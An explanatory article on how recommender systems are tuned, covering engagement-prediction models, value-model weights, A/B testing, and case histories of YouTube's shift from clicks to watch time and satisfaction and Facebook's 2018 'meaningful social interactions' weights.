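# How recommender systems are tuned: the loop that predicts engagement and the human loop that sets its weights

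## The two loops and how they fit together

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large pool a particular person will see. Recommender systems fill the Facebook feed, the YouTube home page, the Explore tab on Instagram and the listings of online shops. The pool may hold billions of items, but only a handful fit on the screen, so the order in which the software ranks them largely determines what the person sees.

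Two optimisation processes, one inside the other, set that order. In the inner loop, computers automatically and repeatedly train statistical models on logs of past user behaviour to predict how likely each user is to click, like, comment on, watch or report each item. A round of training takes hours or days. The outer loop is slower, and people have traditionally run it. Engineers and managers decide how much each predicted action, such as a comment, should count, or change what the models predict. They test the new version on a sample of live users for weeks and keep it if the company's chosen metrics improve.

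Companies keep many of the details secret, so outsiders rely on engineering blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. *How Platform Recommenders Work*, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, uses such sources to reconstruct a design shared by every major news and social platform about which enough is publicly known. These sources are better evidence of how a system works than of why a company built it that way.

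### One request through the pipeline

Facebook (2021) explained its News Feed to engineers with the example of a hypothetical user, Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system first gathers his inventory, which includes every post that his friends, groups and pages have shared with him since his last login. It also includes older posts he didn't scroll far enough to see, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. This inventory averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day.

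A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. In the main pass, larger neural networks estimate how likely Juan is to like each remaining post, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula combines those estimates into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score. A last pass applies rules about variety to the whole list, so that Juan does not get one video after another.

Other recommender systems follow much the same sequence of candidate selection, prediction, scoring and re-ranking. Candidate selection is a bigger task on Instagram's Explore tab, which shows posts from accounts the user may never have heard of. Meta (2023) reported that several retrieval methods pull thousands of candidates out of billions, a small network narrows them down, and a heavy network makes full predictions for the best 100. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a page written for users, gives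 the same figure. Engineers train the small network to predict which items the heavy network would rank near the top. Once they retrain it, a change in the final ordering also changes which items reach the heavy network.

Re-ranking on Explore follows business rules. The system can remove or demote items that other software has flagged as potentially harmful, and can keep posts by one author from appearing in a row.

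### What the prediction heads learn

Each row in the training log describes a user, an item, the circumstances in which the item appeared, and what the user then did. For every action the row holds a label, 1 if the user took the action and 0 if not. Ranking networks usually share most of their layers and end in several outputs, one for each action. These outputs are the prediction heads. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its model parameters, so as to lower a loss. For a head k that predicts probability p when the label is y, the standard loss is

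L_k = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Suppose the like head predicts a probability of 0.10 and the user likes the post. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.30. It would have been 0.69 if the head had predicted 0.50. If the user scrolls past instead, the loss for a prediction of 0.10 is only 0.11. Over many rows, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often people act.

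That expression does not depend on whether the action benefited anyone. The log records a comment as y = 1 whether it thanks the author or insults them, and a head that predicts insults accurately counts as good by this standard. Thorburn and colleagues describe the models' objective as "predictive accuracy".

Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes two similar checks that Instagram's engineers run on their models. Calibration is the predicted rate of an action divided by the observed rate. A model that predicts 1,200 clicks where users make 1,000 has a calibration of 1.2, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 1. Normalised entropy is the model's average loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the model is no better than that constant guess at separating likely from unlikely actions. If either number leaves its healthy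 range for any type of action the model predicts, Instagram counts the whole model as unstable.

The inner loop also repeats quickly. On Explore, Meta can retrain the ranking networks every hour on new data, so their predictions can adjust to sudden changes in what people look at.

### The value model

A list of probabilities does not rank anything until a formula turns it into a single number. That formula is the value model; some companies call it a scoring function or a utility. In its commonest form it is

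score = Σ w_k p_k + other terms

where p_k is the predicted probability of action k and w_k is the weight that someone has given that action. The other terms carry information that does not predict engagement, such as a penalty for a post that a classifier thinks likely to be low-quality news. Weights can be negative. In the version that Meta published for Explore, the predicted chance of a click and of a like add to the score, and the predicted chance that the user will tap "see less" subtracts from it.

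Consider two posts competing for the top of a feed, and two sets of weights for like, comment and share.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 5, 10 | Score with weights 1, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

If a comment is worth five likes, B ranks above A because its extra comments outweigh A's extra likes. If a comment is worth one like, A ranks above B. The order flips at a comment weight of exactly 3. The same six predictions produce both feeds, without any retraining. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order, so multiplying all three by ten would not change it.

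This is why engineers like the arrangement. At Pinterest, the ranker scores about 2,000 candidates for each request. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sum applied to those scores as the main control for responding quickly when business priorities shift.

The separation between prediction and weighting is incomplete, though. If a retrained comment head starts predicting comments at twice their true rate, the effect on the feed is the same as doubling the comment weight. Pinterest updates its ranker often, and according to Zhou and colleagues, weights tuned against an earlier ranker can become outdated. Calibrating predictions in the inner loop therefore also protects decisions made in the outer one.

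In a weighted sum, an action that a person rarely takes gets a probability near zero, so it barely affects that person's ranking. Facebook counted this as an advantage. Facebook also lets the weights in its formula differ from person to person, reasoning that some people express themselves more by liking and others by commenting.

Not every value model is a plain sum. Shopee, an online marketplace, multiplies some predictions together. The production score in *OneRank* (2026) is

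s = a · p_ctr · p_cvr · price + b · p_ctr · ecpm + c · relevance

Here p_ctr is the chance of a click, p_cvr is the chance that a click leads to a purchase, and ecpm is a measure of advertising revenue. The product in the first term is the sales value Shopee can expect from showing the item. For example, a 5% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a purchase after the click and a price of $30 give an expected value of three cents. The coefficients a, b and c are the weights, which Shopee tunes to balance the user's experience against its business objectives.

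The value model's weights can be confused with loss weights, which balance the losses of the different heads when one network learns to predict several actions at once. *ReAlign* (2026), a paper on re-ranking, distinguishes loss weights, which an algorithm learns during training, from "business importance" weights, which people set by hand and the system applies when it ranks. Only the business importance weights are weights in the value model's sense.

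Platforms choose the weights in several ways. Facebook surveyed users about which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and used the answers to decide how much each prediction should count. Thorburn and colleagues add that a platform may have to revise its weights when its interface changes. If designers enlarge the like button, people press it more readily, and each like becomes weaker evidence that they valued the post. Few companies disclose their weights, though X has published some of its own.

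### Engagement as means, retention as end

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as a set of user behaviours that occur during normal use of a product and that someone believes correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. Examples include clicks, comments and viewing time. Retention, by contrast, is whether people keep coming back over weeks and months. Companies often measure it by counting daily active users.

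Large platforms generally pursue engagement as a way to retain users. Their managers would usually accept fewer likes this month if it meant more people would still be opening the app next year. This priority is hard to see from outside because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, and because managers often give individual teams short-term engagement targets, which are easier to measure.

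The value model consists mainly of engagement because engagement provides feedback on every post, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want revenue, contented users or some civic good, but these goals don't help an algorithm choose between two posts for one person at one moment, since nobody can trace the long-run effect of that single choice. A user's decision to quit the app, for example, follows from thousands of ranking decisions and can't be attributed to any one of them.

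Engagement is therefore a proxy, and increasing it doesn't always advance the goal. A headline that withholds the key fact attracts many clicks, as the click head correctly predicts, but readers who find nothing worthwhile in the article may come back less often. Companies also value engagement for its effect on other users. A comment can give others a reason to visit, so a platform may accept slightly lower retention among the people in a test in return for more activity that others can see.

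In the outer loop, companies use three kinds of metric. A north-star metric measures the long-run outcome that a change should improve. A proxy metric stands in for the north-star metric because it moves faster or is less noisy. A guardrail metric is one that a new version must not worsen beyond a set limit.

### The outer loop, step by step

There are few public descriptions of how companies decide on ranking changes. Stray and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, wrote one from their joint experience, but they warn that it doesn't match any particular company. Reports from individual platforms show how long the steps take.

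**Proposal.** Someone on a product or machine-learning team suggests a change, such as a higher weight on comments, a new prediction head or a different network. If the aim is new, the team must also invent a way to measure it. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that wants to show a wider range of political views. Human raters judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, and engineers train a model on those judgements to score future lists.

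In an **offline check**, engineers run the new version against logged data. According to Meta, where good historical records exist, a test of new settings takes hours to set up instead of weeks. But the logs record how people reacted to what the old version showed them, so there are few recorded reactions for judging a version that would have shown quite different posts. Pinterest reduced this problem by serving randomly chosen weights to a slice of its traffic. To evaluate a new rule for setting weights, Zhou and colleagues count only the requests for which the rule would have picked the weights that the user actually got.

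Engineers check cost at this stage as well. Instagram replays recorded traffic through a candidate model to find how many machines it would need.

In an **A/B test**, the company assigns users at random to the current version or the new one and compares the two groups' averages. Because assignment is random, a holiday or a big news story affects both groups alike, so a difference larger than random variation would explain is the effect of the change. Netflix runs controlled experiments on nearly all proposed product changes, including new recommendation algorithms.

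Live tests vary in length. *Task-Blind No MORE* (2026) reports a two-week test of a new ranking model on the feed of nearby people in Momo, a Chinese social app. Time in the app rose 3.0%, comments 3.6% and sustained private chats 2.0%. Kuaishou, a short-video app, tested the new scoring components in *UniRec* (2026) on 5% of its traffic for nine weeks. App usage time rose and then held steady, which matters because people sometimes respond to a change only while it is new. How much a test of this length can show about retention is a separate statistical problem.

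**Launch review.** Momo's six metrics all improved, which makes a launch easy to approve. Metrics often conflict, though. Stray and colleagues write that if political variety goes up and engagement goes down, the internal stakeholders negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. At Pinterest, decision makers had to choose between competing movements in the metrics without knowing clearly which trade-offs were possible. Computing cost also matters. Meta's rule of thumb is that doubling a model's cost might be worthwhile for 1% more time spent in the Instagram app, but probably not for 0.05%.

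Once a team has approval, it can launch a model quickly. At Instagram, automation cut launch time from days to hours, and launches rose from a few a week to more than ten.

**Holdout.** After launch, a company may keep a small group of users on the older version for months. Comparing this group with other users shows the combined effect of dozens of launches, which may differ from the sum of the small gains measured for each. Instagram's register of models records which are baselines and which are holdouts. Teams also set guardrails so that a later change elsewhere doesn't undo the improvement unnoticed, and they keep checking whether the metric has drifted from what it is supposed to measure.

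At Pinterest, the full cycle of choosing new weights, from idea to launch, often took weeks to months. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human workflow at YouTube allows roughly one to ten experiments a week. Training a ranking model there takes hours, while live feedback takes days or weeks. The paper also reports that people spent several months tuning the settings of an existing reward by hand and found no combination that improved both the metric for YouTube as a whole and the metric for the relevant part of the site.

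### The two-level formulation

Wang and colleagues, whose main subject is handing this work to language-model agents, state the relation between the loops in two lines:

θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

In the upper line, θ stands for the model parameters, D for the logged data and L for the training loss. Φ is the configuration, which is everything someone must set before training begins. Training finds the parameters θ* with the lowest loss under that configuration. In the lower line, M is the north-star metric measured in live use, and G and C express limits such as a ceiling on training cost. The outer loop looks for the configuration whose trained model does best with real users.

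Comparing losses is a sensible first filter for some parts of Φ, such as the choice between two network designs that predict the same labels. It fails when Φ includes the definition of success. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained only to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction together, because clicks are easier to predict. The inner loop's loss therefore cannot be used to choose its goal, so that choice still requires a live test.

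For YouTube, Φ consists of the training algorithm, the network architecture and the reward, which is the rule that combines user signals into the label the model learns. Changing the reward requires retraining the model. Pinterest and Explore apply their weights later, to finished predictions, so one could write the weights separately, as M(θ*(Φ), w). Φ and w both belong to the outer loop, but w can change in an afternoon because it doesn't require retraining.

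People have usually set most of this by hand, including the weights, the reward, the actions to predict, the rules on variety and the number of candidates at each stage. Explore alone has hundreds of such settings, and software can search for better values for some of them. Meta's engineers use Bayesian optimisation, in which a program uses the results of past trials to choose the next. The engineers choose the settings to vary, the metric to raise and the limits on harm to other metrics, and the program then runs the search, sometimes for more than a month.

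Pinterest went further and used a model to choose weights for each request. Zhou and colleagues allowed it seven values for each of two weights, 49 combinations in all, and kept the other weights unchanged. Successful sessions, a core engagement metric at Pinterest, rose by 0.13%. As in the earlier case, people still decided what the system should aim for, by setting a single number between 0 and 1 that controls how much it favours saved posts over views of related ones.

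### Where the framing comes from, and where it is loose

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), a paper on ranking that builds understanding across social divides, describes an "optimization stack" of four levels. At the top, people design the system by deciding what to predict, how to weight each prediction and which data to collect, often with large numbers of A/B tests. Below that, training optimises the accuracy of the predictions. Next, the value model selects the highest-scoring items for each request. At the bottom, users and creators adjust their behaviour to get what they want from the system.

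The inner loop is the accuracy level of this stack, and the outer loop is the design level. Ovadya and Thorburn use "bilevel optimization" for a different pair, accuracy and value, which both run automatically, so the term is easy to misread as referring to the two loops here. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray had already distinguished models trained for accuracy from weights chosen to express value, but did not treat the two as nested problems.

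*LabelCraft* (2023), a paper on short-video recommendation, formally nests one optimization inside another. The lower level fits a recommender to a set of labels. The upper level adjusts the model that generates those labels so that the resulting recommender does best on the platform's objectives. The YouTube equations have the same structure, but there is a large difference in how success is measured. *LabelCraft* uses held-out logs, while YouTube's north-star metrics can be measured only in live use.

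The mathematics of bi-level optimization applies only partly to these two loops. *Bi-Level Optimization for Generative Recommendation* (2025) defines a bi-level problem as one whose outer objective depends on the optimal solution of the inner problem. The usual methods compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in the outer settings would alter the result, and use it to adjust those settings. A live metric doesn't provide that gradient. A company gets a noisy estimate of how much version B beat version A, and its staff then have to decide what to try next.

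Companies test new versions of a recommender much more rigorously than they devise them. *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* (2024) argues that the industry measures new versions by a strict protocol but finds them by optimising a loose proxy. Whether a test succeeds then depends on whether the new proxy happens to track performance better than the old one. The outer loop keeps the best of the versions that somebody thought to try, so calling it an "arg max" overstates how well it optimises.

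At the lower level, a model that retrains every hour never reaches a final θ*. Its training data also depend on past weights, because the logs record how users reacted to feeds ranked with those weights. In practice, M is several metrics, and the company revises their relative importance as its priorities change.

No one person holds all of Φ, either. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models. They rank comments and notifications as well as posts, and each part of the app uses separate models for successive stages of ranking. Meta gives each team a quota of computing capacity, and some teams may launch freely within that quota. Each team tests its changes while other teams are changing the same product.

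## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube's engineers have several times changed what their models predict, as well as the weight each prediction gets. They switched from predicting the chance that a viewer will click to predicting how long the viewer will watch, and later added a prediction of the rating the viewer would give in a survey.

### The 2012 change

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team trained the algorithm to maximise clicks, and views surged. In a Business Insider interview republished by VideoNuze, Goodrow gave an example of what went wrong. A user searches for footage of a recent fight and clicks on a thumbnail of a punch, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user backs out and tries other videos with the same result, and the system counts each click as a success.

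In March 2012 YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* told creators that time watched would become the leading signal, though clicks would still count. The company compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. YouTube explained in a later post that it was also counting the views that followed a recommended video. Some creators had shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, but this didn't help because YouTube was optimising the length of the whole viewing session. In October YouTube began ranking search results by watch time too, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

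Daily views fell by about 20% as soon as the change launched, but the number of visitors stayed the same and watch time rose. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, and YouTube later said total watch time had kept growing by 50% a year. One creator, who had quit his job to make what Goodrow called misleading videos, told Goodrow he would have to go back to work. YouTube also had a commercial reason to prefer longer viewing, because it left room for more advertisements.

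The sudden drop in views is good evidence that the old system had been producing clicks of little value. The long-run growth in watch time is harder to interpret, because YouTube published no comparison with a holdout group on the old ranking, and many other things changed on the internet in those years. The new system was also built to raise watch time, so that growth is weak evidence that viewers were better off. The steady number of visitors is more reassuring, because it is closer to a measure of retention.

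YouTube soon began to measure its own success by watch time too. According to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026), the company set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. The model in the inner loop was now learning to predict watch time, while people in the outer loop used watch time to judge new versions. Using the same measure in both loops makes its flaws hard to notice, because a change that adds hours of viewing people regret counts as an improvement in both.

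### A click classifier that estimates watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how the ranking network learned the new target, the expected watch time of each video the system might show, counting zero seconds if the viewer doesn't click. The engineers still trained the network as a click classifier, but they weighted each example with a click in proportion to the seconds watched and gave each example without a click a weight of one.

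*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* works through why this succeeds. The argument is short. Take N showings of similar videos to similar viewers, of which k led to clicks with watch times T_1 to T_k. If the network gives them all the same click probability p, the loss is

L = −[ (Σ T_i) log p + (N − k) log(1 − p) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds that the network learns:

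p / (1 − p) = Σ T_i / (N − k)

Write P for the true click rate, k/N, and E[T] for the average watch time per showing, Σ T_i / N. Then

odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T]

The approximation holds when P is small. In logistic regression the odds equal e^z, where z is the network's raw output. To rank videos, YouTube therefore computed e^z and used it as the estimate of expected watch time, instead of converting z into a probability.

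Some invented numbers for the fight example show the effect:

| | Showings | Clicks | Average watch after a click | Expected watch per showing | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight footage | 1,000 | 20 | 300 s | 6.0 s | 6.12 |
| Man talking about the fight | 1,000 | 60 | 40 s | 2.4 s | 2.55 |

An ordinary click classifier would rank the video of the man in his living room first, because people click on it three times as often as on the footage. The reweighted classifier ranks the footage first by a wide margin. Its estimates are 2% too high for the footage and 6% too high for the other video, and the error grows with the click rate. At a click rate of 30%, the estimate would be 43% too high, so the method suits pages where viewers click on only a small share of the videos they see.

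The multipliers on training rows take effect before the model makes any prediction, and they never appear in a value model. YouTube had now built its preference for watch time over clicks into the training.

### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

A single prediction can't distinguish a video people watch and enjoy from one they watch and dislike. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a YouTube ranker with two groups of prediction heads. Engagement heads predicted clicks and time spent, and satisfaction heads predicted behaviour such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Training used cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no actions and squared error for time and ratings.

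Heads that share all their lower layers can interfere with each other when their tasks have little in common. Zhao and colleagues therefore split part of the network into several small networks, called experts, and gave each head a gate that decides how to mix them. For head k and input x,

f_k(x) = Σ g_k,i(x) · f_i(x)

where f_i is the output of expert i and the gate values g_k,i add up to 1. The head then makes its prediction from f_k. In the trained system, the satisfaction heads tended to rely on a small subset of the experts, while some engagement heads shared several with one another. In about 20% of cases the gates collapsed and stopped using most of the experts. Randomly switching off experts during training, with a probability of 10%, cured this.

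The live tests compared each design with a small network whose heads shared all their lower layers. They measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by survey ratings.

| Design | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers (baseline) | 3.7 million | – | – |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
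| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The experts improved both metrics at each level of computing cost. Zhao and colleagues call the gains significant but publish no confidence intervals, so the smallest gains are hard to judge.

They also dealt with position bias. People click on the top video partly because it is at the top. A model trained on those clicks concludes that the video is appealing and puts it at the top again. Click rates on YouTube fell steeply from the first position to the ninth, but that fall mixes the effect of position with the fact that better videos sit higher. To separate the two, the engineers added a small side network that sees only such things as the video's position and the viewer's device:

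output = main network (viewer, video, context) + side network (position, device)

To correct for position bias, one of many biases, the side network learns the part of the click rate that position explains during training. When the system ranks new videos, it treats position as missing and relies on the main network. This method raised the engagement metric by 0.24% in a live test. Feeding position into the main network as an ordinary input lowered the metric by 0.07%, and a third method, which trained the network to ignore position, changed it by 0.01%.

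People still decided how to combine the heads. The system used "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand for good results on both engagement and satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues don't spell out the formula, but the natural reading is

score = p_1^w_1 · p_2^w_2 · … · p_n^w_n

In that form each weight is an exponent. If one head predicts twice the true rate for every video, every score rises by the same factor and the order stays the same, whereas in a weighted sum the same error can change the order. The engineers often found that offline and live results disagreed, so accuracy on logged data was a poor guide to the right settings.

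### From a few survey answers to a prediction for everyone

In a 2021 post, YouTube explained why it had stopped treating all watch time as equal. Goodrow described in the post how he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five.

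In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), Google researchers Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues compared ratings with behaviour across more than two million interactions with survey answers on an unnamed commercial platform. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same fraction of an item, so completion is a weak guide to what any one person thought.

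About 2% of surveys got a response, and only one in thousands of the engagement signals came with a rating. A ranker needs a value for every candidate video, so engineers train a satisfaction head on the answers they have. It uses information about the viewer, the item and the circumstances to estimate the rating that any viewer would give any item. YouTube checks its own version by comparing its predictions with answers held back from training.

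However, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found in a large Google dataset that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score, so the people who answer are not typical. Suppose that half of all viewing is of tutorials, whose viewers answer 3% of surveys and give an average of 4.6 stars, and half is of livestreams, whose viewers answer 1% and give an average of 3.8. The average across all viewers should be 4.2, but the survey average is 4.4 because tutorial viewers supply three quarters of the answers. A model trained on those answers also has less data on livestreams and tends to make larger errors there.

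The remedy was a second head that predicts whether a person will answer at all. The satisfaction loss then gives each answer a multiplier equal to one over that predicted chance:

L = Σ (1 / r) · loss(actual rating, predicted rating)

The sum runs over the surveys that people answered, and r is the predicted chance of an answer. An answer from a livestream viewer now counts three times as much as one from a tutorial viewer, which restores the average of 4.2. Very small values of r would let a handful of answers dominate, so the engineers capped the multipliers and accepted some bias to keep the estimate stable.

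In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most among users who seldom answer surveys and rose slightly among those who answer most often, which is roughly what a working correction would produce.

However, the correction can only adjust for differences that show up in the model's inputs. If two people look the same in the data and the disappointed one closes the survey, the model can't detect from the log that an unhappy answer is missing. Checking predictions against held-back answers doesn't help, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that most methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training, which makes it hard to keep sparse satisfaction signals aligned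 with plentiful behavioural ones.

### The reward takes over from the weights

YouTube tuned the weights in its ranking formula by hand in 2019 and later used Bayesian optimisation. In *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), Wu, Zhao and colleagues explain that their team wanted to replace the formula altogether because each new weight makes the search for good values harder. This discourages engineers from adding predictions or trying a more flexible formula.

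They turned to reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over time. The large ranking model still predicts clicks, watch time and other behaviour. A small network, with roughly 10,000 model parameters, takes those predictions as inputs and learns how they relate to the rewards that follow. From any moment t, the total it tries to predict is

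r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count.

Wu and colleagues assume that a viewer reads down the list and, at each video, clicks, moves on or abandons the list. A viewer who abandons one list may come back to YouTube through the home page or search, so leaving has some value too. They define a video's lift as the expected future reward if the viewer clicks on it, minus the expected future reward if the viewer leaves. For a single kind of reward, they prove that the best order sorts videos by

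p_click / (p_click + p_abandon) × lift

A video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 4 scores 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) × 4 = 2.0. A second video with a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 3 scores 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) × 3 = 2.5. The second video ranks higher even though viewers are half as likely to click on it, because it is much less likely to make them leave before they see the videos further down.

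The first, simplified version beat the tuned formula by 0.21% on YouTube's main measure of long-term satisfaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the chance of abandonment gained another 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). The tests lasted on the order of weeks, so "long-term" describes how YouTube defines the metric more than the length of the tests.

One test in the series shows how optimizing for one page can hurt YouTube as a whole. The team set the value of leaving to zero, as if a viewer who abandoned the list were gone for good. Suggestions on the watch page, where the system first launched, then contributed 0.20% more to the satisfaction metric, and a team judged only on that page would have launched the change. But the metric for all of YouTube fell by 0.46%.

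This design still uses weights, but software sets some of them. YouTube has secondary objectives alongside satisfaction, and the system combines the lifts for all the objectives in a weighted sum. Engineers choose a minimum correlation between the combined score and each secondary reward. The software then keeps adjusting the weights to meet those minimums while disturbing the main objective as little as possible. One change to the network's architecture moved a secondary metric by 13.15% before the automatic adjustment was added, and by 1.46% afterward. The engineers still tune the constraints through live experiments.

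Most of the human judgement has moved into the reward. The main reward in the Learned Ranking Function is the viewer's satisfaction with what they watch. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues describe the general recipe, which combines engagement with predicted survey ratings by adding or multiplying them, perhaps after raising one to a power. A simple made-up version is

reward = minutes watched × (predicted stars / 5)^a

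Ten minutes of a video rated 2.5 stars earns a reward of 10 if a = 0, when only time counts, and 5 if a = 1. Six minutes of a video rated 5 stars earns 6 in both cases. The order flips at about a = 0.74, so whoever picks the exponent is making the kind of choice that used to go into a weight. But nobody has to decide what a predicted click or like is worth, because the network learns that from the rewards that follow.

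Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues tested such a reward live in a model that selects candidates. Satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased, both by statistically significant amounts. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, though the reward included neither. This is useful support because likes come from a different group of people and a different kind of action than survey answers.

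Wang and colleagues now use language-model agents to propose rewards for YouTube's ranker. They warn that a model may get better at predicting a poorly designed reward while user satisfaction falls.

### What YouTube says it optimises now

YouTube's help page says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said much the same in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*. In September 2026, he said of viewers who sit through a long video hoping for a payoff that never comes, "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable" (quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*). He added that YouTube looks at both the minutes people watch and the share of the video they watch, since five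 minutes of a two-hour video may mean something different from all of a five-minute one.

In the 2021 post, Goodrow noted that YouTube doesn't want to recommend videos claiming the Earth is flat, even though someone may be very satisfied with them. Human evaluators rate videos and channels against published guidelines, engineers train classifiers on those ratings, and the system demotes what the classifiers flag as borderline. Demotion doesn't always reduce watch time, which rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos.

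Critics doubt that YouTube's priorities have changed as much as the company says. Mozilla argues that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. The system that Zhao and colleagues described that year did predict satisfaction as well as engagement, but they didn't publish the weights, so we can't tell from their account which counted for more.

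The same dispute reached a Los Angeles court in February 2026, in a case over whether Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user's mental health. Goodrow, by then a vice president of engineering, testified that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time". Channels TV reports that he also argued that endless scrolling would mean the recommendations had failed. The plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that listed viewer engagement as a priority, and told jurors that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price.

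The technical papers partly support Goodrow, since they show that the models are trained to optimise for survey-based satisfaction among other things. But valued watchtime still measures time, so maximising it favours recommendations that keep people watching for longer, provided they would give the videos four or five stars. YouTube hasn't published the formula that would show how much weight ratings get relative to watch time.

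## Facebook: the "meaningful social interactions" weights

Facebook doesn't publish its weights either, but many of them became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. Reporters used the documents to reconstruct how Facebook re-weighted its News Feed in 2018 and adjusted the weights afterwards.

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that the company's teams never fully worked out why, but concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the problem. The teams feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook.

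In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave well-being as the reason, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation". This public motive was compatible with a private interest in keeping users. In an internal training video, an employee argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

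### How Facebook chose the points

Facebook adopted the new goal in November 2017 and had its first set of weights by the end of December. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* quotes a note in which employees asked how to choose the weights rigorously "in a little over one month".

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five large countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

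Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. A weight chosen this way partly measures how much a comment encourages its recipient to post again, which differs from how much readers benefit from seeing the post.

These were the points for the first half of 2018, according to Metz:

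| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz describe event replies slightly differently, with some worth 5 points and others 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points rather than 30.

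Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that Facebook's research looked limited, because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Under the definition Facebook chose, a five-word insult counted the same as a five-word message of condolence.

Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to judge its own success. In the reconstruction by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the ranking formula was roughly the usual weighted sum multiplied by an affinity score:

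score = affinity × Σ w_k p_k

Affinity reflects how close the user is to the person who posted. Even without an affinity term, a model trained on behaviour can learn whether someone engages more with friends than with brands. In the institute's essay, the term is therefore interpreted as a deliberate preference for friends, even where that means losing some short-term engagement.

Facebook used MSI in both loops, which hid the metric's flaws, as had happened with watch time at YouTube. A feed that provoked more long arguments between friends counted as an improvement.

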